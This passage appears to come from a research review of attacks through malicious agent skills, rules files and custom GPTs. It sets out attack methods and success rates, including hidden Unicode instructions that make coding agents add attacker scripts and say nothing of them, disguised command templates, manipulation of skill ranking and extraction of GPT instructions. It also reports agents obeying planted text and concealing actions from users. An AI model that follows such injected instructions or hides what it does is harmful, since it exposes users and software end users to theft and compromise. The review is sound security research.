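| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 95.8 | 30 |
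| GLM-5.1 | 92.4 | 30 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 90.2 | 30 |
| MiMo-V2.7 | 74.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 30 |

An attack counts as successful here if the agent ran the planted script, whether or not damage followed. Any damage would also depend on the agent's permissions and network access.

The figures apply to an attacker who can keep testing against the victim's own model, but someone who uploads a skill to a registry cannot be sure which model will load it. Jia and colleagues refined skills against GLM-4.7 and ran them unchanged on other models. The success rate was 79.8% on MiniMax-M2.1, 49.8% on GPT-5-mini and 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are closer to what a single published skill might achieve, though they still depend on a skilled attacker and an installed skill.

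The choice of model mattered much more here than the choice of agent product. The first four models in the table gave results in OpenClaw within about four percentage points of their results in Claude Code. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) compares Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, with about 2,800 runs each, and finds that results depended more on which agent read the skill than on which of six models wrote it. The two agents normally use different models, so the model could still be the main cause. The study also counts a run as a success if the agent only showed signs of intending to execute the harmful command, which makes its rates hard to compare with the others.

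Most of these experiments end after a single task, but users may keep a skill for months. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark from June 2026, covers attacks at different points in a skill's use and reports success rates of up to 86.3%.

### Whether an agent finds and chooses the skill

Before an agent can obey a malicious skill, a person or an agent has to choose that skill. In May 2026, Saha, Faghih and Feizi studied this step in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, using the 20 leading ClawHub skills in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), 100 in total. In the search and selection tests, they changed only the wording of SKILL.md, not what the skills did.

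Many registries search by converting the user's query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranking skills by how close their embeddings are to the query's. In a test using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, adding a short piece of text, equal to about 1% of an average SKILL.md file, gave the altered skill a higher score than the original in 86.14% of cases.

The researchers then ranked each altered skill against the 20 leading skills in its category. It reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. A random ordering would put it in the top ten about half the time and in the top three about one time in seven, so the 56% is better evidence than the 80% that the wording matters.

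ClawHub's ranking also counts downloads. Saha and colleagues imitated this with their own formula and gave the attacker 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills. The altered skills beat the comparison skills in 74.14% of cases. In a test with newly published skills and no downloads for the attacker, they won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, which suggests that good wording helps most before competing skills have gained downloads.

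After a search, the agent must choose between the results. To test this step, the researchers gave an agent two versions of the same skill that differed only in one sentence added to the description. They ran 2,000 trials with each of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B). On average, the agent chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Gemma and Qwen chose it more than 80% of the time. The researchers tried four kinds of unsupported claim, about matters such as the skill's abilities or trustworthiness, and all four made the agent more likely to choose the altered version.

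A real choice would often involve more than two skills, and the alternatives would differ in more than one sentence. Multiplying the 77.6% by a success rate from Skill-Inject would not give a valid estimate of the risk of the whole attack, because the models and tasks are different and the skills in the selection test were harmless. The experiment also did not measure how often human users install what an agent recommends.

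### Results for models released since mid-2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released several generations of models since the Skill-Inject tests. The best newer results on prompt injection show much lower attack success rates, but they come from tests that placed the injections in fetched content rather than in skills.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection and reported the results in the model's system card, a safety report published with the model in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of a benchmark for indirect injection. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus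 5 was 0.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

These are large improvements, but it isn't safe to assume that they carry over to skills, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

Attacks rarely succeeded against Opus 4.5 on one prompt injection benchmark, but this did not guarantee similar resistance to malicious skills. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in the benchmark, by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. In Skill-Inject, fairly simple instructions succeeded against the same model in 15.9% of the always-harmful cases. The tests differ in attacks, tasks and scoring, so the gap does not measure how much more dangerous skills are.

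Even when malicious instructions arrive in fetched content, newer models often obey them in some settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra controlling robot arms. Instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and device driver output succeeded in 81.82% to 90.91% of cases, and none of the models refused or asked for confirmation. Across all the study's tests, including openly harmful requests from users, the attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72.22% at low reasoning effort to 94.29% at high effort. More reasoning made the agent better at finishing the task, including the harmful part.

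*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 450 attack tasks, and skills are one of nine routes by which hostile instructions reach the agent. The researchers tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, each in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. An attack counted as successful only if records from the agent and its computer confirmed the intended effect, such as leaked data or a deleted file. This is stricter than Jia and colleagues' check that a script ran.

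The highest success rate was 68.44%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 in Codex. This rate combines all nine routes, so it is not the success rate of malicious skills alone. The results varied more between models than between agent products, as in Jia and colleagues' comparison of Claude Code with OpenClaw.

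## Tests and measurements of rules files and custom GPTs

Researchers demonstrated an attack through rules files in March 2025, seven months before the first demonstration with skills.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar Security named its attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot the Rules File Backdoor. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes a rules file that appears to contain ordinary advice on writing HTML but also contains an instruction that a human reader cannot see.

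Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. Some control how neighbouring letters join, and others switch the direction of the text. A screen may show nothing where these characters are, but a language model still receives them and can read a message encoded in them.

In the demonstration, the researchers asked Cursor to create a simple HTML page. Cursor added a line that loads a script from a site the attacker controlled, and did not mention it in its reply. The hidden text had described the script as a security requirement and instructed the agent not to mention it. A second video shows the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

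The instruction is "virtually invisible", as Pillar describes the attack, but the line it adds to the generated page is plain text that a developer can find by reading the code. The developer might still not recognise it as hostile, because many legitimate pages load scripts from other sites. Pillar, which offers its own scanner for rules files, gives no success rate for the attack.

The main victims are the people who use the finished software. The attacker's script runs in the browsers of the site's visitors, while the developer's computer may be unharmed. Sandboxing the agent does little to prevent this, because the agent only writes code in the project, as the developer asked. Karliner mentions other possible results, such as weak encryption, login checks that can be bypassed, and debugging code that leaks passwords.

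A rules file also spreads easily because it is part of the project. Everyone who works on the project receives it, and usually so does anyone who forks the project (makes their own copy on GitHub) or uses it as a template. Attackers can also post a rules file on a forum or propose it to a public collection. When Pillar did its research, GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes did not show the hidden characters, so a collection's maintainer could read everything on the screen and still approve a poisoned file.

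*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how .cursorrules files, Cursor's older format for rules, enter projects. Of the commits (saved sets of changes) that added such a file, 60.7% changed more than ten files, which makes it easy for a reviewer to overlook one. About 40.7% of the .cursorrules files appeared within a day of the project's creation. Templates would produce both patterns, as would developers setting up new projects by hand. Developers never changed 67.3% of the files after adding them, so a poisoned file could remain for a long time.

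### How Cursor and GitHub responded

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this position two days later after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on github.com when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning can alert developers to invisible instructions in a rules file, but it does not help those who download a project without viewing the file on the site. It also does not flag hostile instructions written in plain English.

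Karliner's timeline lists no later change by Cursor. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises public vulnerability records that describe a related problem in Cursor 1.7 and earlier. These versions loaded a project's rules automatically, and combined with permissive settings, the rules could let an attacker run commands on the developer's computer. The version limit suggests that Cursor fixed this in a later release, but the problem concerned commands that the agent runs, so the fix would not necessarily stop a rules file from putting bad code into a web page.

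### The AIShellJack experiment

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding agents run commands from a poisoned rules file. They took five files from awesome-cursorrules, a popular public collection, and paired each with a real open-source project. They built a testing system, AIShellJack, with 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

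The instructions came from a library of commands that companies use to test their security software. The researchers removed words such as "steal" and "adversary" from the descriptions and put each description in a standard template that presented it as part of the work. In each test, they added one instruction to the rules file, asked the agent to reorganise the project's code according to the rules, and recorded every command it ran.

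Cursor in Auto mode, where the editor picks the model, followed the instructions in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. The researchers also compared editors and models on a TypeScript project, running each of the 314 instructions once per combination of editor and model.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Auto | 83.4 |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9 or 76.8 |
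| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 |

The paper gives two different figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor, but with either one, both models obeyed far more often in Cursor than in Copilot. A model's test results in one editor may therefore be a poor guide to its safety in another. In Jia and colleagues' experiment with skills, however, changing the agent product moved the results by only about four percentage points.

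The success rates define success broadly, counting an attack if what the agent ran included at least a fifth of the expected command's parts, or even one part that was not routine setup. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic labels were 99.1% accurate and that 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action.

A bigger problem is that the headline figure of 84% covers 314 instructions that differ greatly in how much harm they do, so it is not a rate of data theft. One instruction lists the computer's environment variables, which are settings that sometimes include passwords. The list is useful to an attacker, but the command doesn't send it anywhere, and developers run the same command for ordinary reasons. With Cursor in Auto mode, the 56 instructions for exploring a system succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, while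 the nine for stealing data (exfiltration) succeeded 55.6% of the time.

The agents could also run any command without asking. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that many developers choose this setting, but users who approve each command have a chance to stop the attack. To test whether blocking the terminal would stop it, the researchers changed the template to make the agent write the malicious commands into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the resulting file contained malicious commands. These would run when the developer next started the program, without the editor asking for approval. The researchers did not test how many developers would notice the commands first.

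The wording around an instruction mattered far more than the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, the attack worked 15 to 19 times with each of five user requests. Of five versions of the template, the two with weaker framing worked zero times and once, while the other three worked 15 to 19 times. This resembles the results for skills, where plainly malicious commands failed and disguised ones often worked. An attacker needs only one template that works, but the experiment's high success rates apply to the template it used, not to rules files in general.

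In their 2026 article, Liu, Zhao and colleagues repeat these results for the same editor versions and call the weakness "a fundamental architectural flaw". They are right that the editors mix trusted and untrusted text, but a gap of more than 30 points between two editors running the same model suggests that design choices within that architecture also matter. The figures describe products and models from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current models would follow injected instructions.

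### Configuration files that act before the model does

Attackers can also use other files in a project to attack the program around the model. In Claude Code, a poisoned project configuration file could run code before the developer had typed a request, approved anything or seen the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Liu, Zhao and colleagues list similar flaws in Codex, Cursor and the editor Zed.

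A model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help against attacks that work without instructing the model. Such attacks exploit ordinary software bugs, which a vendor can fix, for example by ignoring a project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the project. This kind of fix doesn't work for a malicious rules file, because the feature is meant to have the model read the rules and act on them.

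An attacker can combine both methods. In GitHub Copilot, hostile text in a source file could make the agent turn on automatic approval of commands in the project's VS Code settings, which let it run further commands without asking. In the Windsurf editor, even a file's name could carry an injection, because the editor copied the name into the model's prompt. These vulnerability reports show that the attacks were possible, but not that criminals used them.

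### What studies of public rules files looked for

No known published audit has searched public rules collections for malicious instructions, so the share of shared rules files that are malicious is unknown. Neither the AIShellJack results nor the registry counts for skills can be used to estimate it.

The largest available study examined the topics that rules files cover, rather than their security. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 .cursorrules files from 11,427 public GitHub projects, dating up to September 2025. They read a random sample of 65 rules files, 14 of them in Cursor's newer format, and sorted their contents by topic. Most of the text concerned code quality, project structure and maintenance.

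The researchers also looked for "security smells", their term for patterns that may be risky without being vulnerabilities. These made up about 1.5% of the coded passages and included private file paths, links to internal documents and contradictory instructions. One file gave "banana" as the default key for signing login tokens. Advice like this can lead an agent to write insecure code even though the file's author meant no harm.

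If malicious files were rare, a sample of 65 would probably contain none, and the researchers were not looking for them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) covers Cursor rules from 401 projects, but it too classifies the kinds of guidance developers write and does not test whether the rules are safe.

An audit of rules files would be practical. The median .cursorrules file is only 3.26 KB, so a person can read one in a few minutes. Software can easily find hidden characters. Checking visible instructions would take more judgment, for the same reasons as with skills.

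### Two threats that studies of custom GPTs often merge

Research on custom GPTs uses the term prompt injection for two threats with different victims. An author can harm the people who use a GPT, through its instructions or a connection to an outside service. A user can also trick a GPT into revealing the instructions and files its author wanted to keep private. Only the author's attack corresponds to a malicious skill.

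The best-known early test, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023), examined attacks by users on GPT authors. The researchers tried to extract the instructions of 216 GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by third parties, and succeeded with 210 (97.2%) within three attempts. All 24 attempts to obtain an author's uploaded files also succeeded.

Authors tried to prevent this by telling their GPTs to refuse such requests. Yu and colleagues had four experts attack GPTs defended this way, each with up to ten attempts per GPT. They claim that the experts got past the defences in every case, but their results show that three of the four failed to extract the instructions from a GPT that could not run code. A later paper, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), reports extraction success rates of 88.54%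 to 95.31%, depending on the category of GPT.

These figures matter to authors who put valuable or private material into a GPT. They are not evidence that 97% of GPTs endanger their users. Extraction can even protect users, who otherwise cannot read a GPT's instructions. Researchers extracted the instructions of a GPT that explained how to cross borders illegally and found that its author had included a jailbreak, text meant to make the model ignore its safety rules.

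### Harmful GPTs in OpenAI's store

The border-crossing example comes from *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of OpenAI's GPT Store. The researchers searched the store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and found 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for violations of OpenAI's policies. Two people then reviewed the 3,166 high-scoring GPTs and agreed that 2,051 violated the policies.

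Shen and colleagues call these GPTs "misused". They make up 0.27% of the collection. The largest categories were illegal activity (710 GPTs), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). Many offered betting tips or promised to disguise machine-written text, and one author published 97 GPTs in four hours for evading AI-text detectors. The 0.27% figure is not the share of GPTs that attack their users, because people who choose a misused GPT generally get what they wanted and any harm is to others.

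The researchers could not see the instructions of all these GPTs, so they judged each one by what its author chose to display. The count would therefore also miss GPTs with harmless descriptions and hostile instructions, which would be the most dangerous to users.

Shen and colleagues separately checked web addresses, which comes closer to measuring harm to users. They extracted 26,275 domains from the GPTs' public information and looked them up in VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four companies did, and found 50 such domains displayed on 446 GPTs (about 0.06% of the collection). The companies labelled 33 of the domains as phishing, 28 as malware and two as spam, with some overlap.

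One author made 21 GPTs that promoted a trading platform. Their link led to a site that VirusTotal rated safe, but that site redirected visitors to a phishing site. Another author's 80 GPTs, covering tasks from programming to logo design, displayed a link to a suspected malware site. Users had interacted with these GPTs 139,435 times, but the study does not show how many people clicked the link or were harmed.

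Hostile instructions can also make a GPT put links in its answers. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes a GPT that the researchers built to do this and deactivated right after taking screenshots. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) summarises earlier demonstrations in which GPTs steered users towards vulnerabilities, injected malicious material and stole information. These demonstrations don't measure how many GPT authors do such things.

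### What running on OpenAI's servers prevents

A custom GPT does not run on the user's computer, so it cannot carry out most of the attacks in AIShellJack, such as searching the disk for passwords or scheduling a program to run later. It runs any code in OpenAI's sandbox.

OpenAI can also remove a GPT for everyone at once, whereas nobody can recall a poisoned rules file after thousands of people have copied it. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later. However, five GPT authors in the study published new misused GPTs after losing earlier ones.

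OpenAI says that authors cannot read the conversations people have with their GPTs. But a GPT can have actions, which connect it to outside services, and whoever runs such a service receives the data the GPT sends. In *GPTracker*, 4.39% of the misused GPTs used actions, compared with 2.58% of those without an identified policy breach. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,286 GPTs and found 44,102 parameters, the separate pieces of information that a GPT can pass to an outside service, or about eight per GPT.

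Even a legitimate travel GPT has to send the user's destination to an outside service to find a flight, and a malicious one could also ask for details it does not need and send those. Shen and colleagues checked the addresses of 590 outside connections with VirusTotal, which flagged none as malicious. This check cannot show what a service does with the data it receives.

Running a GPT server-side also doesn't protect users from bad answers. If a GPT writes insecure code and the user copies it into a project, the vulnerability ends up in the finished software, as it does with the Rules File Backdoor.

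### Review rules and the move to plugins

When OpenAI launched the GPT Store, it announced a review system that combined human and automated checks (*Introducing the GPT Store*). According to its current help pages, OpenAI may check a GPT automatically before the author can share it more widely. Authors need a builder profile with a verified identity, and can display a website only after proving that they own the domain. Each public action needs a link to a privacy policy.

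These rules make authors easier to trace, but they do not show that a GPT is safe, because someone who runs a phishing site can prove that they own it. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not review the content of the privacy policies, and that only 92 of the 109 outside domains in the study had a working policy link. One GPT linked to a placeholder address.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, so the store's rules will soon matter less. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) reports that people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs. Affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create them on 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted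 from sharing*. Workspaces that meet the US government's FedRAMP security standard are exempt from the creation cutoff, and some others have approved extensions.

OpenAI wants GPT authors to move to plugins, which bundle instructions with connected apps and have little in common with the ChatGPT plugins it shut down in 2024. Info Data explains that a GPT's instructions become a skill during migration, while authors will often have to rebuild its actions with supported connectors or MCP servers. A hostile instruction would move with the rest of the text unless OpenAI screened it out. Since OpenAI offers plugins in both Codex and ChatGPT, instructions written for a chatbot on OpenAI's servers could end up in an agent that runs commands on a developer's computer.

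## What audits of skill registries counted

Published rates of dangerous skills in public registries range from under 1% to nearly half. Two researchers examined suspicious skills and judged 0.16% of their whole collection to be deliberately harmful, while ClawHub's own scanners marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things.

A flagged skill is one that a scanner marks as risky, whatever its author intended. For example, a scanner may reasonably flag a skill that looks up opening hours on public websites because somebody could plant hostile text on one of those sites, even if nobody has. A confirmed malicious skill is one that people judged to be deliberately harmful after reading it or watching it run. These reviews take time, so researchers usually scan the whole registry and then examine only some of the flagged skills.

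The percentage of malicious skills also depends on the size of the registry, and it can fall as the registry grows even if no malicious skills are removed. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco stated in March 2026 that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, which was ClawHub's size in early February. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 skills there on 9 March, and 800 would be 4.3% of those. Zhao and colleagues found 66,157 in a snapshot taken on 20 April, and 800 would be 1.2% of those.

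### Risky patterns in a quarter of skills

In December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues crawled the registries skills.rest and SkillsMP for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They found 42,447 listings and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared.

The researchers first used fixed patterns and a package of text classifiers to search each skill for warning signs, such as code that sends data to an outside address. A hit from either made the skill a candidate, which produced 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate and confirmed or rejected the finding. The researchers required more confidence to reject a pattern match than to confirm one, so doubtful cases tended to stay flagged. The system flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of all those searched.

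About half of these skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity problems, such as installing a software package without specifying an exact version. Another 8.1% had medium-severity problems, and 5.2% (1,619 skills) had at least one high-severity pattern. The researchers describe the high-severity patterns as "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but their evidence doesn't support this.

The paper assigned a severity to each pattern in advance, regardless of what a particular skill is for. One high-severity pattern is downloading a script and running it. A real example in the paper does this to install Google's cloud software, as many honest developers do. Another high-severity pattern is reading stored credentials, and the examples include programs that load the login tokens they need to reach the user's own accounts.

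The researchers also read the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23 of them. Since only about a quarter of the worst cases looked clearly malicious, malicious skills are probably a minority of the other 1,532 high-severity skills. The 23 make up 0.07% of the dataset, which is a minimum for the malicious share because nobody read the rest by hand.

In an appendix, the researchers describe a further check in which they ran 25 skills that the scanner had rated both severe and near-certain. Of these, 18 behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results and three were legitimate security-testing tools. This conflicts with the ethics statement, where they write that their analysis was purely static and that they ran no potentially malicious skills.

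The scanner often flagged security-testing skills for what appeared to be legitimate work. It flagged 67.4% of them, since a tool that tests for weak passwords has to handle passwords. When the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills, 68.3% behaved like legitimate tools.

The paper also reports vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of text-only skills, a ratio of about 1.7. It describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that figure is an odds ratio. The difference in rates may partly reflect that dangerous patterns are easier to find in code than in prose.

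### How many of the flagged injections are real

Prompt injection was the rarest of the four categories in the study. The scanner flagged 209 skills (0.7%) for it, compared with 13.3% for data exfiltration, 11.8% for privilege escalation and 7.4% for supply-chain risks. The category covers instructions that override the user's wishes, are hidden in comments or invisible characters, tell the agent to send out its conversation, or subtly steer its decisions. One case was a code-review assistant with 312 stars on GitHub. Hidden comments in its SKILL.md told the agent to approve any code that contained a certain remark and to send parts of the conversation to an outside address.

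When injections are this rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if a scanner flags only a small share of harmless skills. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 26 of which contain an injection, a scanner with 78.4% recall would find about 20 of the 26. If it correctly left 99.5% of harmless skills unflagged (its specificity), it would also flag about 50 of the 9,974 harmless ones. It would then flag about 0.7% of all skills, although only 0.26% contain an injection, and about 71% of its alarms would be false.

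The same reasoning works backwards from the flagged rate. The flagged rate is the sum of the injections that the scanner catches and its false alarms:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

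The estimated prevalence of injection depends heavily on specificity. With a flagged rate of 0.7% and recall of 78.4%, the estimate is 0.89% at 100% specificity and about 0.26% (0.002 / 0.779) at 99.5%. At 99%, the formula gives a negative number, so the best estimate is zero because false alarms alone could account for every flag.

Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the correction only to their overall rate. With 82.5% recall and 94.2% specificity, it raises the rate from 26.1% to 26.5%. The change is small because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. The team measured recall and specificity on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand.

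Of the same 200 skills, 37 were labeled as containing a prompt injection and 163 were not. The scanner's 89.2% precision implies three or four false alarms among the 163, for a specificity of roughly 98%. Specificity across the full dataset must have been higher, at least about 99.3%, because a 2% false-alarm rate would have produced about 600 flags and the scanner raised only 209. If recall was 78.4%, the true rate of prompt injection in the full dataset is between zero and 0.9%.

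The recall figure is also open to doubt. The two researchers found injections in 18.5% of the hand-labelled skills, more than 25 times the 0.7% that the scanner flagged in the full dataset. They had deliberately included extra flagged skills, but vulnerabilities of all kinds were only slightly more common in this sample (31.5%) than in the full dataset (26.1%). They may have picked injection cases on purpose, which would explain the gap. Or they may have labelled injections more broadly than the scanner did, in which case the scanner misses most of them and 0.7% is too low.

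### The Snyk audit and its headline

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned every skill they could obtain from ClawHub up to 3 February 2026, along with the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. Their employer, Snyk, sells security software and built the scanner, which combines fixed rules with several language models. They report on 3,984 skills, counting each pairing of author and skill name once. New versions of a skill therefore do not inflate the total, but copies an attacker uploads under another account do.

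The scanner found at least one problem in 1,467 skills (36.82%) and at least one critical problem in 534 (13.4%). Only malicious code, suspicious downloads and prompt injection count as critical. The most common finding, in 17.7% of ClawHub skills, was that the skill reads third-party content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that such skills are often benign, and that the high and medium categories measure exposure to risk rather than intent.

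Snyk (2026) reported prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, or about 104, in a table in its blog post. The number of confirmed malicious payloads was 76. The post's title, which begins "Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", overstates prompt injection by a factor of about 14 and confirmed malicious payloads by a factor of about 19. The 36% and 1,467 are the share and number of skills with any security issue, including skills that merely read web pages.

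The post also differs from the technical report on hard-coded passwords and keys, which it puts at 10.9% of ClawHub skills instead of 0.7%. This is probably a copying error, since 10.9% is the rate for suspicious downloads. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, later restates the results and again gives 0.7% for passwords and keys and 2.6% for prompt injection.

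The team manually confirmed 76 skills as malicious, and the scanner detected prompt injection in 91% of them, or about 69. If all 76 belong to the ClawHub set, as the report implies, roughly two thirds of the skills flagged for injection were confirmed malware. That share is much higher than the correction suggests for *Agent Skills in the Wild*, although the two scanners and their definitions differ.

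All 76 skills also contained malicious code, so the 91% does not mean that most attackers relied on instructions alone. Snyk uses the term prompt injection broadly. In a sample scan in its blog post, the scanner applies the label to a fake prerequisite, a setup step that presents malware as software the skill needs. The same step also triggers warnings for malicious code and suspicious downloads. A study that counted only text meant to change the model's behaviour would probably have found fewer injections.

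The 76 are 1.9% of the skills scanned. The true number was higher because the team did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged. At least eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub on the day of publication.

The scanner found no critical problems in the top 100 skills on skills.sh. This is good evidence of a difference in suspicious downloads, because a 10.9% rate would almost certainly have produced some hits in 100 skills. The evidence for prompt injection is weak, because if 2.6% of skills contained it, a random set of 100 would still have none about 7% of the time.

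### From 98,380 skills to 157

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deliberate attacks from careless work. They collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or hiding a function from the user, and its design indicated intent.

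The researchers searched the skills for fixed patterns and had GPT-5.2 read the instructions, which produced 4,287 candidates (4.4%). They ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded its network connections and file access. They started each skill several times with different inputs, but stopped every run after 60 seconds. The recordings showed something suspicious for 762 candidates. Two researchers then examined the logs and code separately, and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were benign tools such as password managers.

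A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). The actor presented each one as a connection to a different well-known brand, and they shared 26 identical lines of text. In those lines, the actor assured users that their credentials would never leave the computer, but the skill installed a script from a server the actor controlled. The remaining 72 skills make up 0.07% of the collection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish two types of attack. "Data Thieves" (110 skills) download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and send them away, and do not tell the agent to override its rules. "Agent Hijackers" (16 skills) tell the agent to override its rules but do not download and run outside code. One skill for handling email told the agent to copy certain messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Another, for the chat service Slack, forbade the agent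 to use its tool for asking the user questions. Eight skills used both methods, and the other 23 used neither.

The distinction is useful because a monitor that watches programs could catch a Data Thief and miss an Agent Hijacker. The researchers found that downloading code and overriding instructions rarely occur in the same skill, with an odds ratio of 0.11 (1 would mean no association), but this is weaker evidence for two separate strategies than it looks. The dominant actor's skills come from one template, so nearly all of them download code. If none of them contained an override, excluding them raises the ratio to about 0.4, which could be due to chance in a group of 72.

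The study counted 632 separate harmful elements in the 157 skills, and 84.2% of them were in SKILL.md files. Most were not prompt injections, since instructions that manipulate the agent account for only 33.1%. Much of the rest consists of ordinary commands that an attacker wrote into SKILL.md instead of a script.

The confirmed set also contains at least one skill that was probably not a real attack. This PowerPoint skill has the backup script described earlier and almost certainly comes from the 2025 demonstration by Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a demonstration from a crime, and the script would send out a user's presentation in either case.

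The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation of their findings. The removals offer some support, but the registries were acting on the researchers' own reports and had little reason to defend an unknown author.

### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues started with the registries' own security labels. In March 2026, these labels marked 46.8% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious, along with 23% of those on skills.sh and 6% of those on SkillsDirectory. The registries use different scanners, so these percentages are not a reliable way to compare how dangerous the registries are.

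Registries that use several scanners tend to have higher totals, because a skill is counted if any one scanner flags it. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned and OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9%. The registry's 46.8% is higher than either, so it probably includes every skill that at least one of them flagged. On skills.sh, the three scanners flagged 3.8%, 7.7% and 13.8%. The researchers found that at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of 62,219 skills on skills.sh, and they don't explain the difference from 23%.

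Counting repositories instead of skills raises the rate again. At least one scanner had flagged at least one skill in 45.9% of the repositories behind skills.sh. Among repositories with highly installed skills, the share was 61.4%. A repository with 20 skills has 20 chances to be flagged, so this method is more likely to count large collections as flagged.

To test how many alarms deserved concern, Holzbauer and colleagues looked at the software project around each skill. A skill that manages servers looks alarming alone but unremarkable inside a project for managing servers. They selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had rated high risk, which gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no linked GitHub repository, and skills at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download 2,887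 of them.

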